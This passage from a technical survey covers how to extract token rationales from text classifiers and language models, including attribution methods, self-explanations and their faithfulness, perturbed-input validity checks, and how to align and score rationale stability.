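Brinner and Zarrieß compared these methods on film reviews, using a classifier built on the language model BERT. Shapley sampling scored 0.728 for comprehensiveness, against 0.496 for LIME, 0.415 for occlusion and less than 0.3 for gradient times input. Brinner and Zarrieß don't find this surprising, since Shapley sampling measures the effect of adding words, which is nearly what the evaluation measures. The methods hardly differed in their overlap with human marks, with F1 scores between 0.425 and 0.436.

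### Cutting the scores into a rationale

Attribution methods return a score for every token, so someone still has to decide which tokens make up the rationale. The usual choices are the k highest-scoring tokens, a percentage of the text, every token above a threshold, or the contiguous span with the highest total. Here are some made-up scores for the example sentence, before and after "storyline" replaces "plot":

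| | The | plot / storyline | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reworded | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Only two scores have changed, each by 0.01, but the top two tokens have changed from "acting" and "superb" to "but" and "superb". The Jaccard index of the two rationales is 1/3. Selecting the top 20 percent of tokens gives the same result, because 20 percent of nine tokens rounds to two. With the top three tokens, the rationale is "but", "acting" and "superb" both times, and the index is 1.

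A top-k rationale can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap between the scores ranked k and k + 1. For k = 2 the gap here is 0.01, so the rationale can change when two scores each shift by just over 0.005. For k = 3 the gap is 0.16, so at least one score would have to move by 0.08 or more. Stability can therefore be low even when the scores barely moved, because the cutoff fell between two nearly equal scores. Researchers can only detect this if they keep the scores as well as the masks.

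A threshold of 0.2 would also select the same three tokens in both versions, but thresholds are sensitive to the size of the scores. If a rewording shrank every score by a fifth, the ranking would stay the same, yet "but" and "acting" would fall below 0.2 and only "superb" would be selected.

In both versions, "acting is superb" has a much higher total than any other three-token span. In long texts, though, a near-tie can change every token of a contiguous rationale, but only one token of a top-k rationale. For example, if a review praises the film in its opening and closing sentences and the two passages have almost equal totals, a tiny change can move the entire contiguous rationale from one end of the review to the other.

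Negative scores also require a choice between ranking by signed score and ranking by absolute value. "Thin" counts against the positive label, so ranking by signed score puts it last. Ranking by absolute value puts it fourth, nearly tied with "but" and "acting".

### Choosing the method and length for each text

Researchers usually pick one scoring method, one length and one type of cut for a whole dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, make these choices separately for each text. Their procedure has four steps:

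1. Score the tokens with each of six methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and two based on attention.
2. Form candidate rationales from each set of scores, both as top-k tokens and as contiguous spans, at every length up to a cap of 10 or 20 percent of the text.
3. Mask each candidate in the text and measure how far the model's output probabilities move.
4. Keep the candidate that moves them most.

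They tested it on four datasets: film-review sentences (SST), news articles sorted by topic (AG News), abstracts of clinical trials (Evidence Inference) and reading comprehension questions (MultiRC). The table gives their normalized versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, both of which are better when higher. "Fixed" is the best result on each score from any single method at a fixed length.

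| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, fixed | Comprehensiveness, chosen per text | Sufficiency, fixed | Sufficiency, chosen per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AG News | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| MultiRC | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Comprehensiveness improved on every dataset, but the procedure picks the candidate whose removal changes the output most, which is almost exactly what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency, which the procedure doesn't optimize, fell on every dataset. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute the drop to shorter rationales. When the procedure chose only the length, rationales averaged 16 percent of the text instead of 20 on SST and AG News, and 7 percent instead of 10 on Evidence Inference. Choosing only the scoring method, at a fixed length, gave a better balance, with comprehensiveness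 of 0.41 and sufficiency of 0.44 on AG News.

A flexible length seems useful for very short texts. For "It's just incredibly dull", a fixed length of 20 percent selects only "incredibly", while the flexible method with a cap of 40 percent selects "incredibly dull".

The experiments didn't include reworded texts, but I expect this procedure to make rationales less stable because the candidates from different methods can be nearly tied. If masking LIME's candidate moves the output by 0.41 and masking the attention candidate moves it by 0.40, replacing a word with a synonym could reverse the order and change which candidate is chosen. Different methods often select quite different words, so the whole rationale could change even if each method's scores hardly moved.

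### Optimizing a mask

Brinner and Zarrieß skip the individual scores and search for a whole mask at once. Their method, MaRC, gives each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1, and uses it to blend the word's embedding x with an uninformative embedding b. For b they use the padding token, which models learn to ignore because it only fills up space after a text. The blend and its complement are

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)b

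x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ)x + λb

A mask value of 1 keeps the word in x̃ and removes it from x̃ᶜ. Write L for the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the class being explained. The method then minimizes

−L(x̃) + L(x̃ᶜ) + α₁ (mean of λ)² − α₂ (mean of log σ)

The first term rewards sufficiency, the second rewards comprehensiveness, and the third keeps the rationale short. The last term favours unbroken passages through σ, which controls how far each word's influence spreads to its neighbours.

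Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a spread σᵢ, and the mask value of word j is

λⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−(i − j)²/σᵢ) )

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose "superb" has a weight of 4 and a spread of 2, while "acting" and the "is" after it have weights of −1 and spreads close to zero. The mask values are then 0.98 for "superb", 0.81 for "is" and 0.39 for "acting". "Is" enters the rationale on the strength of its neighbour alone. If a sharp boundary improves the other terms enough, the search can still make one by shrinking σ.

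The smoothing also guards against strange masks that happen to raise the probability. An unrestricted search may find such masks because neural networks can give very confident answers to meaningless inputs. For the same reason, MaRC adds random noise to the embeddings and sets some mask values to 0 or 1 at random in each step. This randomness could make two runs on the same text end in different masks, so a stability study should check how much they differ before it changes any words.

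On film reviews, MaRC scored 0.518 for comprehensiveness and 0.028 for sufficiency, where lower is better. Only Shapley sampling beat it on both. MaRC also matched human marks best, with a token-level F1 of 0.473, but selecting the whole review would give an F1 of up to 0.48. This is because people marked 31.4 percent of the words on average, so selecting everything gives a precision of about 0.31 and a recall of 1. A stricter measure, which counts a passage as found only if it overlaps well with a marked passage, gives clearer evidence that MaRC matches human marks best. MaRC scored 0.163 on it, and the next best method, occlusion, scored 0.125.

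Brinner and Zarrieß also removed parts of the objective one at a time. Without the complement term, comprehensiveness fell from 0.518 to 0.304. Without the smoothing term, comprehensiveness rose slightly to 0.535, but the score for matching whole passages fell from 0.163 to 0.091. Smoothing therefore makes the rationale look more like a human's and barely reduces faithfulness.

MaRC still requires a cutoff, because the finished mask contains fractions. For the token comparison, a separate model predicted what percentage of each review to keep. MaRC also takes two to three minutes per text, so a stability test with 1,000 pairs of texts would take 67 to 100 hours on one processor.

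### Asking a language model to quote its evidence

The simplest way to get a rationale from a language model is to ask it which words support its answer. Its response is called a self-explanation. Language models output text and have no built-in way to mark positions in their input, so a program has to convert the self-explanation into a mask.

*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) sorts the ways of getting labeled spans from a language model into three families. The model can copy out the whole text with tags around the relevant parts, give the numerical positions of the spans, or quote the spans so that a program can find them in the text. Across four labeling tasks, tagging was the most robust, but quoting was competitive and used fewer tokens.

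Quotes often differ slightly from the original. Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, asked models to find the passages in hospital discharge summaries that support a given diagnosis code. Their prompt contained the instruction to keep the wording unchanged three times, because repeating it helped somewhat, but some quotes still didn't match. They therefore wrote an algorithm to find the intended passage:

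1. Take the first seven and last seven characters of the quote, and collect every stretch of the document that begins and ends with them.
2. Repeat this with six characters, then five, and so on down to one.
3. Compare the words in each stretch with the words in the quote, and give it the score below.
4. Keep the stretch with the highest score if it is above 1.7, and otherwise discard the quote.

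score = shared words / words in the quote + shared words / words in the stretch

A perfect match scores 2. If the model writes "diagnosis type 2 diabetes" and the document has only "diagnosis diabetes", the score is 2/4 + 2/2 = 1.5, which is below the cutoff of 1.7, so the algorithm discards the quote. If the model replaces one word in a quote of n different words, the score is 2(n − 1)/n, which exceeds 1.7 only when n is at least 7, so a single wrong word is enough to discard a shorter quote. In a stability test, a discarded quote looks the same as a passage the model didn't select, so a copying error would count as a change of rationale.

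Semin and colleagues prevent such errors with LogitMatch, which restricts the language model's choice of each token so that the output always matches a span of the input. But an exact quote may still match more than one position. "Is" occurs twice in the example sentence, and a program that takes the first occurrence would always mark the one after "plot".

Length is hard to control too. In *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, Popovič and Färber (2025) used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to mark the part of a text that supports or contradicts a statement. The share of the text it marked ranged from 7.6 percent for legal contracts to 62.7 percent for a dataset of short texts, mostly because it tended to mark one or two passages whatever the length of the text. A prompt can specify the number of phrases, but the length of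 each phrase still depends on the model.

### How plausible the quotes are

*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) gives the broadest comparison of models' rationales with those marked by people. A later version covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). Each model first classified a text and then, in most tests, gave a rationale only if its answer was correct. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when the selections are identical and 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

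Agreement was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for English film-review sentences, which averaged about 20 tokens. For news articles about forced labour, which averaged 945 tokens, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.48, depending on the model and the type of abuse. It was higher for excessive overtime and violence, which have telltale words such as "hours", than for vaguer categories such as abuse of vulnerability. For claims about climate change, agreement was only 0.12 to 0.24. But the people who marked those texts agreed with each other at only 0.36, so the models' low scores partly reflect a task with no clear right answer.

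The medical coding study found a similar pattern. The best model, Gemini 2 Flash, reached an F1 of 37.3 percent against the words that medically trained annotators had marked, ignoring where the words appeared. Rationales from the attention weights of a specialized coding model scored 8.8 percent. That comparison favours the language model because the attention rationales contained more than ten times as many words as the annotators had marked. Even if they had included every marked word, they could not have scored above about 15 percent.

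When Li and colleagues added human-marked phrases from five documents to the prompt, the F1 for the hypertension code rose from 32.2 to 66.4. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about what the annotators wanted, such as whether a rationale should include every mention of a disease.

Popovič and Färber tried 15 models and 20 prompts on 100 examples they had marked themselves. Exact matches reached at most 30 percent, while the average overlap reached about 70 percent. Models evidently find the right area much more often than the exact boundaries, as did the two annotators in the medical study. In both studies the prompt contained the correct label, so the results show how well a model finds evidence for a given answer but not how it reaches its own answer.

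### How faithful the quotes are

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the phrases a model quotes to explain its classification reflect the text it used to decide. The study covered three small models from 2024: Gemma 1.1 with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Each model sorted 200 food-recall titles into six hazard types and 200 film-review snippets into positive and negative, then named the phrases that had influenced it most.

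On the food recalls, where one or two words such as "salmonella" usually determine the label, the quotes correlated with human marks and with gradient times input. On the film snippets, some quotes matched the human marks exactly and others missed them completely, and the quotes did not correlate with scores from gradients or attention.

The researchers also masked tokens in order of importance, a fifth of the text at a time, to see when the predicted label changed. The quotes did about as well as the gradient and attention scores. Human marks also did well, although the annotators knew nothing about the models. Randl and colleagues conclude that the quotes probably pass the test because they resemble what a person would mark. If so, quotes could be very stable under rewording because people would keep marking the same words, regardless of which words the model relied on.

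The masking test also has weaknesses. Gemma 2B labeled every fully masked recall title "biological", so removing all the evidence did not change the label of the 30 percent of titles it had originally put in that class. The models were also poor at the food task, with F1 scores of 0.30 to 0.36.

Brandl and Eberle reached a more favourable conclusion with newer models. They masked tokens one or a few at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Masking the first 5 to 10 percent of tokens had the largest effect when those tokens came from the model's own quotes. Quotes were at least as effective as human marks and more effective than two gradient-based attribution methods.

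However, the words in a quote have no ranking, so the researchers had to choose an order for masking them. At each step, they masked the quoted tokens that caused the largest drop. They masked tokens from the attribution methods in the order each method ranked them, so the quotes had an advantage. When they masked the quoted tokens in random order, the early drop was much smaller.

The comparison did reveal a problem with attribution scores for language models. The highest scores often went to tokens with no meaning for the task, such as the special marker at the start of the input. In the news articles, they often went to dates and the names of news agencies. Anyone who turns these scores into a rationale should first exclude the markers and the prompt's instructions, which would otherwise take the place of words from the text.

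One can also test a self-explanation by asking the model for a counterfactual, a minimally edited text that would change its answer. The edited words can serve as a rationale, and feeding the new text back to the model shows whether the answer changes. Randl and colleagues found that it did for 94 to 95 percent of film snippets with the two larger models, but for only 11 to 41 percent of food recalls across all three models. The models usually found the right word but edited it in a useless way. Gemma put asterisks around "salmonella", and Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which belongs to the same class of hazard.

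Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated this kind of test in September 2026 with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their prompts named the label that the edited text should get. The table shows how often the edit changed the model's answer, averaged over three prompts:

| Model | Film reviews | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) |
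|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 4% | 20% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 46% | 23% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 90% | 63% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 80% | 87% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 89% | 94% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 87% | 94% |

On average, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points, with most of the gain among the small models. On film reviews, Llama did no better with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and Qwen stopped improving at 32 billion on both tasks. Larger models also made a larger share of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence. On film reviews, that share rose from 33 percent for the smallest Llama model to 50 percent for the largest, and from 30 to 59 percent for Qwen.

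One of the three prompts asked the model for an extractive rationale, a list of the words that had caused its answer, and then told it to change only those words. This prompt gave the closest match with human marks in 15 of 20 comparisons, but it didn't reliably make the edits more effective. With the largest Qwen model, the success rate on film reviews was 83 percent, compared with 94 percent when the model could edit freely. Asking for a list of words first can therefore make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

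Successful edits are only indirect evidence that a model can identify the reasons for its first answer. Replacing "dull" with "superb" would sway almost any sentiment classifier, so a model can succeed by using general patterns of sentiment. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the model may have listed the right words but replaced them badly.

The 2024 results from Gemma 1.1 and Llama 3 are old, and their weakest figures come from a model with 2 billion parameters. Even the September 2026 study used model families from 2024. Its trend across model sizes suggests that current frontier models would rarely fail to change their own answers on tasks this simple, but that doesn't settle whether the words they quote are the ones they used to reach those answers.

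## Making changed inputs that should keep the same rationale

A stability test needs pairs of texts that ought to have the same rationale. Researchers make them by swapping words, rewriting sentences, adding text, changing the order, introducing typing errors or translating. What the rationale should do depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Example | What the rationale should do |
|---|---|---|
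| Synonym replacement | The storyline is thin but the acting is superb | Stay on "acting is superb" |
| Full paraphrase | The story is slight, though the performances are magnificent | Move to "performances are magnificent" |
| Irrelevant addition | The plot is thin but the acting is superb. I saw it on a Tuesday. | Ignore the new sentence |
| Reordering | The acting is superb but the plot is thin | Move with "acting is superb" |
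| Typing error | The plot is thin but the actng is superb | Stay on "actng is superb" |
| Translation | Die Handlung ist dünn, aber die Schauspieler sind großartig | Move to "Schauspieler sind großartig" |

Synonym replacement is the easiest change to work with because all the other words stay in place. A full paraphrase is closer to how people reword things, but it may share hardly any words with the original. The two are easy to confuse in published results. For example, Sakib and colleagues call their changed texts paraphrases, but they made them by replacing words with synonyms, with a probability of 20 percent.

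Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that a typo preserves meaning as long as readers can correct it. But a tokenizer may split "actng" into more pieces than "acting", so one missing letter can shift every later position in the mask.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested select-then-predict models by adding random words, a random Wikipedia sentence or a sentence written to mislead. For example, they added "The tea looks horrible" to a positive review of a beer. They measured the share of the added tokens that entered the rationale, which should be 0. A model that picked 20 percent of all tokens at random would average 0.2, so this share can only be interpreted alongside the rationale's length. The share is also worth reporting separately from stability, because a rationale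 that kept "acting is superb" and added the whole new sentence would still match the old one perfectly on the original nine tokens.

Translation requires a classifier that handles both languages. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, matched the words of each translation to the English words and added up their attribution scores, so the scores for "20" and "Uhr" together counted as the score for "8pm". They prefer translations to texts with words deleted because translations are natural text, like the text the model saw in training. Attributions agreed less with the English ones in languages the classifier handled poorly, such as Thai, Swahili and Urdu, so low agreement can reflect the classifier's poor performance in a language more than a fault in the explanation method.

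With a language model, one can also change the instructions instead of the text. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) asked models to quote their evidence either before or after writing an explanation. The two sets of quotes had an average Jaccard index of 0.87. This kind of test needs no alignment because both masks cover the same text.

### Invariance and equivariance

An output is invariant if it stays the same when the input changes, and equivariant if it changes in the same way as the input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) uses both properties to test explanations. One of its examples is a model that detects abnormal heartbeats wherever they occur in a recording. If the recording is shifted by two seconds, the model's answer should be invariant. A map of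 the most important part of the signal should be equivariant, which means it also shifts by two seconds. A list of the training examples that most influenced the answer should be invariant, because it doesn't refer to positions in the recording.

For a change g, an input x and an explanation e, the two conditions are

invariance: e(g(x)) = e(x)

equivariance: e(g(x)) = g(e(x))

Swapping the clauses of the example sentence changes the mask from 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 to 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0. An equivariant method returns the second mask for the swapped sentence, while an invariant method returns the first, which now selects "plot is thin". Masks should therefore be equivariant under reordering. When a synonym replaces a single word, no words move, so equivariance and invariance require the same mask.

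Crabbé and van der Schaar score a method by averaging the similarity between the two sides of the equation over all changes of one kind. Some kinds include more than 10³² possible changes, and for those they draw 50 at random. The stability formula used here is similar, but it uses the alignment to map the new mask back to the original text instead of mapping the original mask onto the changed text.

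Their definitions assume that every change to the input can be undone exactly and leaves the model's output identical. Reordering meets both conditions if the classifier ignores word order, so they trained such a classifier on IMDB film reviews. With a model like this, any failure of equivariance comes from the explanation method. Methods that compare the input with a random reference input, such as Gradient SHAP, can fail in this way.

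Most text classifiers' output changes at least slightly when words are reordered or replaced with synonyms. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that results for exactly invariant models don't carry over to nearly invariant ones. One of their image classifiers stayed almost invariant throughout training while its gradients lost their equivariance.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' reports about themselves, which should stay the same if only the framing of a situation changes. All four models tested failed, including GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5. But the test tracked how aversive the models rated the situation, not which words they selected from a text, so it doesn't measure how stable their extractive rationales are.

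### Checking that a change is valid

A changed text should pass five checks before anyone compares rationales:

1. It reads naturally.
2. It keeps the meaning of the original.
3. It keeps the correct label.
4. The model predicts the same label as before.
5. People would accept the same rationale, allowing for words that have moved or been reworded.

A change that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label, but not always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Replacing "acting" with "music" in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" keeps the positive label but changes the meaning, and the rationale can no longer include "acting". The fifth check catches changes that add evidence. If someone appends "A wonderful film", the original content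 and the label stay the same, but "wonderful" is now as good a rationale as "acting is superb".

Automatic methods often produce texts that fail these checks. Morris and colleagues studied two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. People rated from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, where 4 means "agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. In one case, TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original. Morris and colleagues advise against asking raters whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

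Banerjee and colleagues checked separately whether machine translations preserved the meaning of the text and whether the original label still applied. Two bilingual raters read 50 translations in each of four languages. Between 86 and 92 percent preserved the meaning, and the original label was wrong for 2 to 4 percent. The researchers excluded the translations with wrong labels, but similar errors probably remain among the translations the raters didn't read. With only 50 translations per language, one error is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 11 percent.

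### When the prediction flips

The fourth check depends on the model as well as the text. Dropping pairs whose prediction flips makes it easier to isolate changes in the rationale, but the remaining pairs are not a representative sample. Predictions that stay the same after a rewording probably tend to be confident and based on clear evidence, and rationales may be more stable for those texts.

Excluding pairs where the prediction changes matters most when comparing models. Suppose model A gives the same prediction for both inputs in 950 of 1,000 pairs and model B in only 600, and both have a stability of 0.8 on those pairs. If each excluded pair counted as zero agreement, A would score 0.76 and B 0.48. This is too harsh for a main measure, since some of the excluded rationales should change, but it shows how large a difference between models the exclusion can hide.

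A stability study should report the number of pairs before and after each check and, for each kind of change, the share dropped because the prediction flipped. It should also report agreement on the dropped pairs separately. When comparing two models, it helps to recompute both scores on the pairs kept for both models.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reports that 4,473 of 5,673 candidate changed maths problems passed the validity checks, and it lists how many of those belong to each kind of change.

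Comparing the totals for each predicted label can't replace checking whether each prediction stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues report that each label's share of the predictions changed by at most 5 percentage points after their edits. But if 100 predictions flip from positive to negative and another 100 flip the other way, the totals don't change.

### Replacing one word at a time

Zheng and colleagues used a simple procedure to make changed versions of the SST test sentences:

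1. Choose a noun, verb or adjective and hide it.
2. Have BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words, propose 30 replacements.
3. Collect the word's synonyms for all its meanings from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning.
4. Keep the proposals that are also in the WordNet list, and use the one BERT ranks highest. If there are none, leave the word alone.

Each list excludes some bad substitutes that the other includes. BERT might predict "terrible" in place of "superb" because it fits the gap just as well, but WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym. WordNet might list "observed" as a synonym for "watched", but BERT is unlikely to predict it because "I observed a movie" sounds odd. A typical substitution changes "piece of action moviemaking" to "slice of action moviemaking".

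Some bad replacements still get through, partly because WordNet's list covers every meaning of a word. Of ten randomly chosen examples in the paper, one changed "A loving little film" to "A loving short film", which replaces a word expressing affection with one describing the running time. Another changed "not so much bad as bland" to "not so often bad as bland". A third changed "is" to "be", which broke the grammar.

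Five graduate students each checked 20 changes. They judged that 91 of the 100 kept the sentiment, and the paper reports that the old rationale was still adequate in all 91. The second figure is weaker evidence because the raters apparently never had to judge the rationale for those 91 changes. In the sample question in the paper's appendix, raters consider the rationale only if they say the prediction should change, and for these changes they said it shouldn't. A text may also have more than one adequate rationale. For example, a review with three compliments may have three.

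The nine invalid pairs give a rough limit on how much invalid inputs could distort the results. Suppose the rationale changes in 30 of 100 pairs. Even if those 30 include all nine invalid pairs, the rationale still changes in 21 of the 91 valid ones, or 23 percent, so invalid inputs could explain some of the instability but not most of it.

Replacing several words at once makes a change in sentiment more likely. If each replacement has a 91 percent chance of keeping the sentiment, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four replacements in a sentence keep it is 69 percent. Sakib and colleagues used a 20 percent setting, which would replace up to about four words in a 20-word sentence, and they describe no check on whether the meaning stayed the same.

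### Checking meaning in both directions

WordNet can't check a full paraphrase. A common alternative is to turn both texts into vectors and measure how close they are, but this can miss a negation. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) note that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may be scored as very similar. They instead used models trained to judge entailment, which means whether one text must be true if another is.

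Each rewording had to entail the original text and be entailed by it. "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" entails "The acting is superb", but the reverse doesn't hold, so a rewording that drops the first clause fails. A rewording passed if at least two of three models assigned a probability of 0.85 or more to entailment and a low probability to contradiction in each direction.

GPT-4o-mini wrote ten versions of each of 200 medical questions, and 1,776 of the 2,000 versions passed an entailment check. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed those and removed 15, less than 1 percent, leaving 1,761. The clinician did not review the 224 versions that failed the check, so it is unclear how many of them were fine. If the check mostly rejects bold rewordings, the remaining versions will make a model look more stable than it is.

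This check would make full paraphrases practical for rationale studies. It would probably also catch errors like "not so often bad as bland". It might miss "be" in place of "is", where the meaning is clear, so a grammar check is still necessary.

Two-way entailment doesn't work for added sentences. If a sentence about tea is added to a beer review, the original review doesn't entail the new sentence. Golsefid requires only that the changed text entail the original, which suits irrelevant additions but is too lenient for paraphrases. "The plot is thin and confusing but the acting is superb" would pass despite the extra criticism, so Golsefid also uses a language model to judge whether the content is intact.

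### Measuring the strength of a change

Golsefid measures how much of the text has changed with

score = 1 − 2M/T

where M is the number of matching characters, found by comparing the two texts in order, and T is the combined length of both. If a program asks for a heavy rewording and gets a light one, the score records it as light. In a stability study, such a score would show whether rationales change only after heavy rewriting or even after tiny edits. But it doesn't measure meaning, as three edits of the example sentence show:

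| Edit | Score |
|---|---|
| "superb" becomes "wooden" | 0.12 |
| "plot" becomes "storyline" | 0.13 |
| The two clauses swap places | 0.51 |

The edit with the lowest score is the only one that clearly changes the label.

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, grade changes to a question by their effect on the reasoning behind its answer. Grade 0 covers paraphrases and any other change that leaves the reasoning intact, while grade 3 covers changes that clearly shift support to another answer. One of their examples changes bacon from a meat to a vegetable, which greatly alters the meaning but makes no difference to the question being asked. On 96 changed questions, grades from the language model Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.89 with a human annotator's grades, while the distance between text vectors correlated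 at −0.10.

A stability test should use only grade 0 changes that also pass the two-way entailment check, because grade 0 alone admits changes like the one to bacon. Grade 3 changes are useful as a control. Le and colleagues distinguish models whose answers stay the same after weak changes from models whose answers change after strong ones, and the same distinction applies to rationales. A method that always selects the first three words would fail the control, because its selection would stay the same when "superb" became "wooden".

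These grades depend on the reasoning the judge has in mind. If a classifier relies on the word "but", a paraphrase that replaces it with "though" removes the classifier's evidence, yet a judge thinking about the acting would give that change a 0. The fifth validity check has the same limit, since people can only say which rationale *they* would accept.

### Random changes or the worst one

For each text, one can average the agreement over randomly drawn valid changes, or search for the change that gives the lowest agreement. The average estimates typical stability, while the minimum over all valid changes is a lower bound on agreement. If nine rewordings leave the rationale intact and a tenth replaces it completely, the average is 0.9 and the minimum is 0. Alkaeed and colleagues report both kinds of measure for answers to medical questions: the share of rewordings that change the answer,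 and whether *any* rewording turns a correct answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

An average stability score applies only to the kind of change used to compute it, so a score from BERT and WordNet swaps doesn't show how stable rationales are when people rephrase a review. Long sentences have more replaceable words, so they produce more pairs and dominate an average over all pairs. Averaging within each text first gives every text equal weight.

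A search rarely covers every valid change, so the true minimum may be lower than the lowest score found. The result also depends on the number of attempts. If 5 percent of valid changes move the rationale, 10 random tries have a 40 percent chance of finding one, and 50 tries have a 92 percent chance. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if the searches were equally thorough.

Invalid changes distort results more when a search selects the changed texts than when they are drawn at random. If 9 percent of randomly drawn pairs are invalid, they can shift the average agreement by at most 0.09. A search picks the text with the lowest agreement, which may well be an invalid one. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits on meaning and grammar, its success rate at flipping predictions fell from over 80 percent to under 20 percent. For a worst-case claim, people should therefore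 check the texts the search found, because a random sample of candidates would miss the problem.

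## Comparing two rationales

A program has to align the changed text with the original before it can compare the two masks. An alignment error looks just like a change of rationale, so alignment needs as much care as the choice of measure.

### Aligning the two texts

When an edit replaces words one for one, each token in the new text corresponds to the token at the same position in the old text. An insertion shifts every token after it. For example, inserting "a bit" into "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" moves the phrase "acting is superb" from positions 7 to 9 to positions 9 to 11. Comparing the rationales by position then gives a Jaccard index of only 1/5, even though both contain the same words.

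In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) add a zero to the old mask for every token they insert, so that the old tokens line up again. They can do this because they made the insertions themselves. If someone else edited the text, a program can find the longest series of words that both versions share in the same order, then fit the remaining words around it.

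Rewording raises a different problem. Suppose a method selects "acting", "is" and "superb" from the original sentence, and "thin", "performances" and "superb" from a reworded version:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | superb |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded | The | story | is | thin | but | the | performances | are | superb |
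| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

String matching treats two tokens as the same only if they have the same spelling. The two rationales contain five distinct tokens and share only "superb", so the Jaccard index is 1/5. Matching by position pairs "acting" with "performances" and "is" with "are". The rationales then share two tokens out of four, and the index is 2/4. The method changed only two selections, dropping the verb at position 8 and adding "thin" at position 4. String matching also penalizes the method for selecting "performances", although the researcher put that word there.

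A free paraphrase might read "Superb performances make up for a thin story", with "superb performances" as the rationale. Matching by position now gives 0, and matching by string gives 1/4. Matching by meaning pairs "acting" with "performances" but leaves "is" unmatched. The Jaccard index is then 1 if the comparison skips unmatched tokens and 2/3 if it counts them. Either rule is defensible, but a researcher should choose one before looking at the rationales and report how many selected tokens were unmatched.

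Programs usually match words by meaning, using word vectors or a word aligner like the one Zaman and Belinkov used for translations. One word can match several, as when "superb" becomes "second to none". If the new rationale contains only "second", someone has to decide whether "superb" counts as selected. Word vectors also tend to place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, so checking a sample of the matches by hand is useful.

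Most work on text explanations avoids these difficulties by restricting the edits. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter et al., 2025) assumes that each step replaces at most one word with one other word, so the edit shows which words correspond. Applying its measures to full paraphrases would require a separate alignment step.

LIME's output limits the choice further. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) describes LIME as removing every occurrence of a word at once when it makes altered copies of a text, so its output is a list of distinct words. The example sentence contains "is" twice, but LIME's list would have only one entry for it, and a reader couldn't tell which "is" mattered.

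### Measuring the overlap

Write A for the set of tokens in the original rationale and B for the tokens in the new one, after alignment. The two most common measures are

Jaccard = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

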